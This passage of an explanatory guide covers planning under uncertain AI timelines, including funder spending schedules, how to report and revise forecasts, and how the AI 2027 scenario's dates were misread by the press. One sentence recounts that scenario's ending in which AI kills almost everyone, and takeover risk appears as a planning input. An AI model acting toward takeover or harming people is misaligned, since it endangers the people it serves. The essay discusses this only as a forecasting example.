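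Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord, accepted that timelines should be broad but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. Few people are preparing for it, and work for it is easier to design because the world would still resemble today's. Greenblatt also considers early arrival more dangerous, so most kinds of work have more opportunity to help, and expects work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes soon.

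This last claim could decide which of the two invented projects is better. The quick project gets 0.49 of its 1.25 points from arrivals after year 6. If it were obsolete by then, it would score 0.75, less than the slow project. Training a researcher probably stays useful, because the researcher can move to a new problem, but a safety test written for one company's current model may not.

Slow work can also be useful before it is finished. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand incomplete research to future AI systems, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. In the example, the two projects would tie if the slow project, left unfinished when the technology arrived between years 2 and 6, were worth just 17% of its finished value.

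Leverage can also reverse one person's career decision. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) gives the example of someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree and then be 40% more effective through 2036. tlevin weights each period by its share of the most important decisions about AI, since people will make some of those decisions after the technology arrives. The shares, which Greenblatt endorsed as rough figures, are 15% before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% after that. The student gives up the first 15 points but gains 18 (40% of 45), so the degree is worth doing.

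tlevin then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of those after 2036 to a third. With the total rescaled to 100, the degree costs 44 points and adds 17. The multipliers come from a survey question about something slightly different, and tlevin says they could be totally wrong. But on the original shares, any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029 is enough to make the degree a mistake.

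Michael Dickens disputes Ord's view that AI specialists already hedge enough. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) lists problems that would remain even if developers could align AI with human intentions, such as permanent mass unemployment and the welfare of AI systems. Most research agendas on these problems assume that conventional research is the answer. In reply to Ord, Dickens said that almost no research report on these problems addresses how to solve them if AI arrives early. The best answer Dickens has found for that case is to pause AI development.

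Dickens is right that such projects should at least state which arrival dates they depend on. Efforts to delay AI are unusual under the weighting rule because they also change p, by making late arrival more likely.

### Early arrival may not offer more leverage

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, which arguments for focusing on early arrival mostly leave out. They compared futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date, they estimated the chances of avoiding a seizure of power by a handful of people, other global catastrophes, leaders with poor values, and failures of collective judgement, then multiplied the chances together.

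Taylor estimated that the future would be worth 1.29 times as much if the technology arrived in 2035 rather than 2027, and MacAskill estimated 1.54 times. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The planner still has to multiply the benefit in each case by the probability of that date.

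Both researchers gave 2045 a lower value than 2035, mainly because they expect China and other authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. Many of their inputs are guesses, and they say that repeating the exercise on another day could easily have put 2027 first. Their advice about who should do what seems more reliable than their ratios. Experienced researchers who can start now should probably focus on early arrival. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because new organisations need time before they can spend large sums well. For improving the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour 2045.

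In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney similarly suggests that staff at AI companies should focus on very early arrival and high-school students on later dates, even if they agree on the probabilities. Delaney finds the arguments for early arrival slightly stronger overall, and so suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile date, which is year 6.1 in the invented example. Delaney calls this simplistic, and a single date would be a poor target for a foundation, which can fund work for several dates at once.

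### Planning for futures in which success is possible

People who agree on when AI will arrive may still disagree about whether to focus on early or late arrival, because they disagree about how dangerous it is. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the danger probably comes from unusually early arrival, so effort should go there. Delaney calls this "firefighting". If catastrophe is very likely, early arrival may be hopeless, and effort may do more good in later futures where people still have a chance. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a card players' term for planning around the cards that could still win the game.

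Focusing on early arrival and focusing on late arrival can both be right, depending on how much the work changes the chance of success. If that chance follows the S-shaped curve that modellers often use, a little extra work changes it in proportion to Q(1 − Q), where Q is the chance of success without the extra work. The effect is greatest when Q is 50%, and small when success is nearly impossible or nearly certain.

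In the table, "early" means arrival in years 2–6 of the invented distribution and "late" means any arrival after that.

| | Success if early | Success if late | Early share, weighted by effect of work | Early share, weighted by chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 5% | 50% | 7% | 4% |
| Optimist | 50% | 95% | 69% | 18% |

The last column shows the result of planning only for futures that turn out well. This makes little difference to the pessimist, who should concentrate on late arrival anyway. But the optimist would give early arrival 18% of the weight instead of 69%, and spend most of the effort on futures that were likely to go well without that effort.

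This kind of planning can turn into wishful thinking, even for a pessimist. Suppose a plan works only if the technology arrives after year 6, the government cooperates and the technical problem is easy. If the last two conditions each have a 30% chance and all three are independent, the plan applies in about 5% of futures. It may still be the best plan available, but to match a plan that helps in every future, it has to do about 20 times as much good in the futures where it applies.

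Some of the convenient assumptions may also depend on other people's work. For example, there might be time to succeed because somebody delayed the technology, but if everyone plans for late arrival, nobody will work on delaying it.

### How fast to spend

A funder also has to decide how much money to spend now and how much to save. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) considers a donor who wants to give the same amount every year until AI makes money irrelevant. Dickens spreads the gifts evenly because early ones have longer to build on each other, while later ones benefit from better information. If AI is equally likely to make money irrelevant in five years or in ten, the donor spreads half the money over five years and the other half over ten, giving 15% of the original sum each year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

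Under Dickens's model with a median of seven years, a donor should give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. The same method applied to the invented distribution yields about 15% in the first year and less than 3% in the tenth. Spreading the money evenly up to the median would mean giving 10% a year, which is too slow at the start because it ignores the chance of early arrival.

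Dickens leaves out investment returns. One commenter thought funds that invest in AI might earn 50–100% a year, which could make saving much more attractive. Dickens, who usually assumes returns of about 5% after inflation, replied that a few years of very high returns are no reason to expect them to continue.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, include investment growth and the effects of past spending. They imagine one funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers, and saving. The funder tries to maximise

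U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well, given the research and influence built up by then. The last term, with d at 2% a year, allows for other disasters that would make the work useless.

The results depend on how quickly spending loses its effect. In the main case, doubling the research budget produces only 23% more new research, which favours spreading the money over many years. Influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years and becomes more expensive as competitors arrive, while research loses about 3% of its value a year. Savings grow by 20% a year at first, but this rate falls towards 8.5%.

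The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Median AGI date | Easy to make safe | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if the median AGI arrival date is 2030, but slower spending if the median is later. Because the curve is S-shaped, modest spending achieves little when the problem is far from solved, so a funder with time does better to save until it can afford enough work to make a difference. With a 2030 median, there is usually too little time for that. In the model, it is only occasionally best for a funder who expects AGI soon to save for late arrival, such as when success is almost impossible now but achievable after a few decades of work.

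Cook and Corlouer estimated that real funders were spending at most 3% a year. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 12–39% in relative terms when the median arrival date was 2030, but by less than 2% when the median was 2050 and the problem was hard. A funder who expects late arrival and a hard problem therefore loses little by choosing the wrong rate.

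The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook thought about some of them for only five minutes. Cook later drew values for most of the inputs at random from ranges and looked for one spending schedule that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan spent about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are far below the 35% for the most urgent case but above what funders were spending.

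The main results also assume that savings grow smoothly. More than half of the wealth behind the estimated budget belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed weeks after the model appeared. Cook's later version allows savings to shrink. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is its poor treatment of research funded by others, which matters most if AGI arrives late. The model also doesn't include any way for the funder to delay AGI, so it can't be used to judge whether delaying it would be a better use of the money.

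Saving effort for later is less attractive once AI has begun to speed up its own development. Under the main assumptions of Gan's model, a company that diverts computing power from customers to safety research should divert a larger share at the start, because early knowledge reduces all the danger that follows. Gan also assumes that learning depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety, not the amount, so the company can't learn faster by waiting until it has more computers.

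## Reporting a timeline and revising it

A forecast needs enough detail to serve planners with different needs. A bank may need the 10th percentile date, while a foundation may need the chance that the technology arrives after year 20. Three to five percentile dates usually cover such needs, if the forecaster also states the event being forecast, the date of the forecast, the chance that the event never happens, the main assumptions and the evidence that would change the numbers.

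A report of the invented expert's forecast could look like this.

| Item | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Event | The technology first passes a stated test, whether or not its owner announces it |
| Date of forecast | 1 January 2027 |
| 10% chance by | End of 2029 |
| 25% chance by | Spring 2032 |
| 50% chance by | Early 2037 |
| 75% chance by | Mid-2048 |
| Never | 10% |
| Main assumptions | Performance must rise 512-fold and doubles about once a year, though the doubling time could easily be five months or two and a half years; nobody deliberately slows the work |
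| Would change the forecast | By the end of 2028, performance has risen 16-fold or has not even doubled; a discovery lowers the requirement; a ban |
| Next review | 30 June 2027 |

Many readers will want only a sentence or two:

> This technology has about a one-in-ten chance of working by the end of 2029 and about an even chance of working by early 2037. It also has a one-in-ten chance of never working.

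### Numbers or words

Forecasters often prefer phrases such as "unlikely before 2030" because they sound less falsely precise than numbers, but people interpret these phrases as very different probabilities. In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

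The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from United Nations climate reports, which define "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. People's estimates were closer to 50% than the reports' definitions. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase reduced the error.

Numbers may also protect a forecaster's reputation. In experiments by Sarah Jenkins and colleagues, when an event happened despite a low forecast probability, participants found the forecaster more credible if the forecast had been a number rather than a phrase. This is useful for anyone who has to report a small chance that a technology will arrive early.

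### How readers heard "2027"

A single-year estimate can still mislead. Toby Ord thinks most people who hear "four years" take it to mean three to five, and feel entitled to complain once the named year has passed. In the invented example, they would take "about ten years" to mean nine to eleven, but the technology has only an 8% chance of arriving in that period.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known case. In the story, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes far better than people at every mental task by December. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

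When the AI 2027 team began drafting its scenario in early 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. Eli Lifland's median was 2031. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode (the single year he thought most likely) and changing it would have meant rewriting much of the story. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

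A detailed story also tends to run faster than its authors' median because it leaves out surprises, many of which, such as a war or strict regulation, would delay AI. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it, yet there is a 63% chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027.

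Some readers took the story for a confident prediction. Inc. magazine said in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The Guardian said he was rolling back his "timeline for AI doom", in an article that the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

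The AI Futures Project published a correction in January 2026. It said that its forecasters had never been confident of any particular year, and that several newspapers had compared the scenario's year, which was a mode (the most likely year), with a different kind of figure from a new model. Some newspapers also attributed Lifland's inputs to Kokotajlo, because the project's website showed Lifland's by default. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but his most likely year had barely changed.

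The project added a paragraph on uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and switched the website to Kokotajlo's inputs. It also wrote to the publications, but only one replied, and it denied any error.

Some critics thought the choice of year was a mistake. One argued on an online forum that the team should have set the story in 2029 or 2030, closer to the authors' medians, because the public would dismiss the warning if 2027 passed quietly. One of the authors replied that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentile dates is fair if the authors are open about it. Another forum member thought that people who see a serious early risk should warn of it even if it is less than 50% likely.

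The critic was right about how people would interpret the year, and Lifland partly concedes this. He says the title made people focus on 2027 more than the team had expected, but also persuaded many of them that AGI could come soon. Setting the story in 2030 would have hidden the early risk. Printing "a one-in-five scenario" under the title would have been a better remedy. Alexander's description was in a separate blog post that most readers of the headlines would never see.

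### What the passing of time does to a forecast

A forecast needs revising even when nothing happens. If the event has not arrived by year s, the chance that it arrives by a later year t becomes

(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

When years pass without the technology arriving, the forecaster removes the probability assigned to those years and scales up the rest. Suppose three years pass in the invented example without arrival or any other news. The forecaster removes the 10% assigned to those years, and the new median falls where the original curve reaches 55%, which is 10% plus half of the remaining 90%. This moves the median from year 10.2 to year 11.6, and the chance of "never" rises from 10% to 11%.

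The median date is now 1.4 years later, but the median wait has fallen from 10.2 years to 8.6. The chance of arrival within the next three years has risen from 10% to 22%, because the hazard rate was very low at the start and has since climbed. A planner who heard only that "the forecast has slipped" might wrongly conclude that preparation has become less urgent.

### Four revisions in a year

In practice, new information also changes forecasts. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026. The table lists different milestones because the group changed which one it emphasised. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

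| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | AGI | 2028 → end of 2030 | 2031 → start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 → mid-2028 | Early 2032 → mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Several | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 → 2027 | About 2030 → 2027 |

The first row shows the total change since April 2025. Part of it came from Kokotajlo's view that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and part came from corrections to the forecasting method. Lifland credits two outside critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, with finding faults in the original model. A forecaster should report the two kinds of change separately, because a corrected mistake is not evidence that the technology has slowed.

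The AI Futures Project based its April revision mostly on coding. The forecasters now estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder must handle tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model impressed him enough that he cut the required task length to one year. Sales of Anthropic's coding tool had reached an annual rate of $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

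In August, the group added new ways of estimating the Automated Coder date, but its forecasts hardly moved. It also announced that from then on, it would assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Its earlier forecasts were unclear on this point, so differences between dates from before and after August may partly reflect a changed assumption.

In the latest revision, on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They moved their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

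Their methods gave a range of dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The median was February 2027 among runs of their model that matched the 1.7 speedup. It was later among runs that also matched a speedup of 1.2 in May, because progress in those runs was accelerating less sharply. A simpler projection gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

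One report should move a forecast from 4% to above 50% only if its evidence is more than 24 times as likely with such a speedup as without it. METR's findings may be that strong, but outsiders cannot tell because of Anthropic's redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". But the 4% came from a model, and such a large surprise is also evidence that the model was wrong, so a forecaster could reasonably revise that far on weaker evidence.

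Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that research may be accelerating. But he argues that going from AI that excels at AI research to AI that outdoes experts in every field may require data from outside AI research, which could take much longer to collect. METR's report does not cover this. This seems a good reason to move the forecast for automated research more than the forecast for AI that can do all white-collar work.

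Workplace evidence also points to slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November blog post, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend implied.

### Honest updating or a receding deadline

Even a well-calibrated forecaster can sound like the common joke that a technology is always ten years away. In the invented example, if ten years pass with no arrival and no other news, the median moves to year 21.2, so the expert who once said "about ten years" would now say "about eleven". But the chance of "never" would also have doubled to 20%, and the expert would have to admit that the technology had not arrived in a period when they gave it a 49% chance of arriving.

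A planner can check a revision by calculating how far the passing of time alone would have moved the median. If three years pass without the technology arriving, the median moves from year 10.2 to year 11.6. An expert who still says "about ten years" at that point has moved it to about year 13, and should have evidence for the extra year and a half.

This method allows a rough check of Kokotajlo's record. His median was 2027 at the end of 2022 and the end of 2030 in January 2026, so AGI seemed about as far away as it had three years earlier. If his 2022 distribution was as wide as the invented expert's and gave no probability to AGI never arriving, three years without AGI would have moved his median to about mid-2029, which accounts for roughly 60% of the delay. His forecasts have since moved earlier again, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that his predicted date always moves later.

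Lifland's median moved earlier five times between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. With no new evidence, the passage of time should have pushed it later, so these moves suggest that Lifland was reacting too slowly to the evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint about the November revisions, saying that many looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously".

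The probability for a fixed date is easier to check than the median. In the invented example, the probability of arrival by year 6 starts at 29%. After three years, there is a 10% chance that the technology has arrived, which raises that probability to 100%, and a 90% chance that it hasn't, which lowers it to about 22%. The weighted average is still 29%, so over many forecasts the rises and falls in such probabilities should cancel out. The check works only if the event stays the same, so a forecaster who adopts a new milestone should keep updating the forecast for the old one for a while.

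### Setting reviews and triggers in advance

Forecasters who decide in advance what would change their minds have less room to explain away evidence against their forecasts. They can start by scheduling regular reviews. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project planned to hold them quarterly, though other work delayed the next one until August.

Planners can also calculate some review dates from the forecast. Suppose a project takes two years and the planner accepts at most a 10% chance of finishing after the technology arrives. In the invented example, the chance of arrival within the next two years is 4% at the start. With no news, it passes 10% after about fourteen months, so the planner can schedule that date now as the latest time to begin.

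Other reviews should happen in response to events. A useful trigger includes a measurement, a date and a planned response, and the forecaster estimates beforehand how likely it is to be met. Some triggers should provide evidence against early forecasts, and others evidence against late ones. The invented expert's report contains two such triggers.

| Measured at the end of 2028 | Chance, as of 2027 | What it would imply |
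|---|---|---|
| Performance has risen at least 16-fold | 22% | Arrival by mid-2031, if the technology ever works |
| Performance has not doubled | 22% | No arrival before 2045 |

These implications are so sharp because the example assumes that each possible rate of progress stays constant. A real trend can speed up or slow down, so a forecaster should treat the dates as strong evidence in one direction but leave some probability on other possibilities.

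A detailed scenario can supply many triggers at once. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same period would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, the pace was closer to 75%. The result also depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction in the February data separately, instead of grouping predictions by type, gave a median of 84%.

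Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, shows how to revise a timeline when an event fails to happen. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant AI succeeding at eight-hour tasks half the time by August. AI fell short of that, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. The test would have been stronger if Greenblatt had published the eight-hour figure when first making the argument.

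Outsiders can press companies for the same kind of commitment. Anthropic had predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this prediction checkable, and predicts that it will be clearly wrong by mid-2027. It was also unclear how likely Anthropic thought its prediction was, though "we expect" suggests more than 50%. If a company gives no probability and no earlier milestones, outsiders can learn little from its forecast until the deadline arrives, and the company can then easily replace it with a later one.
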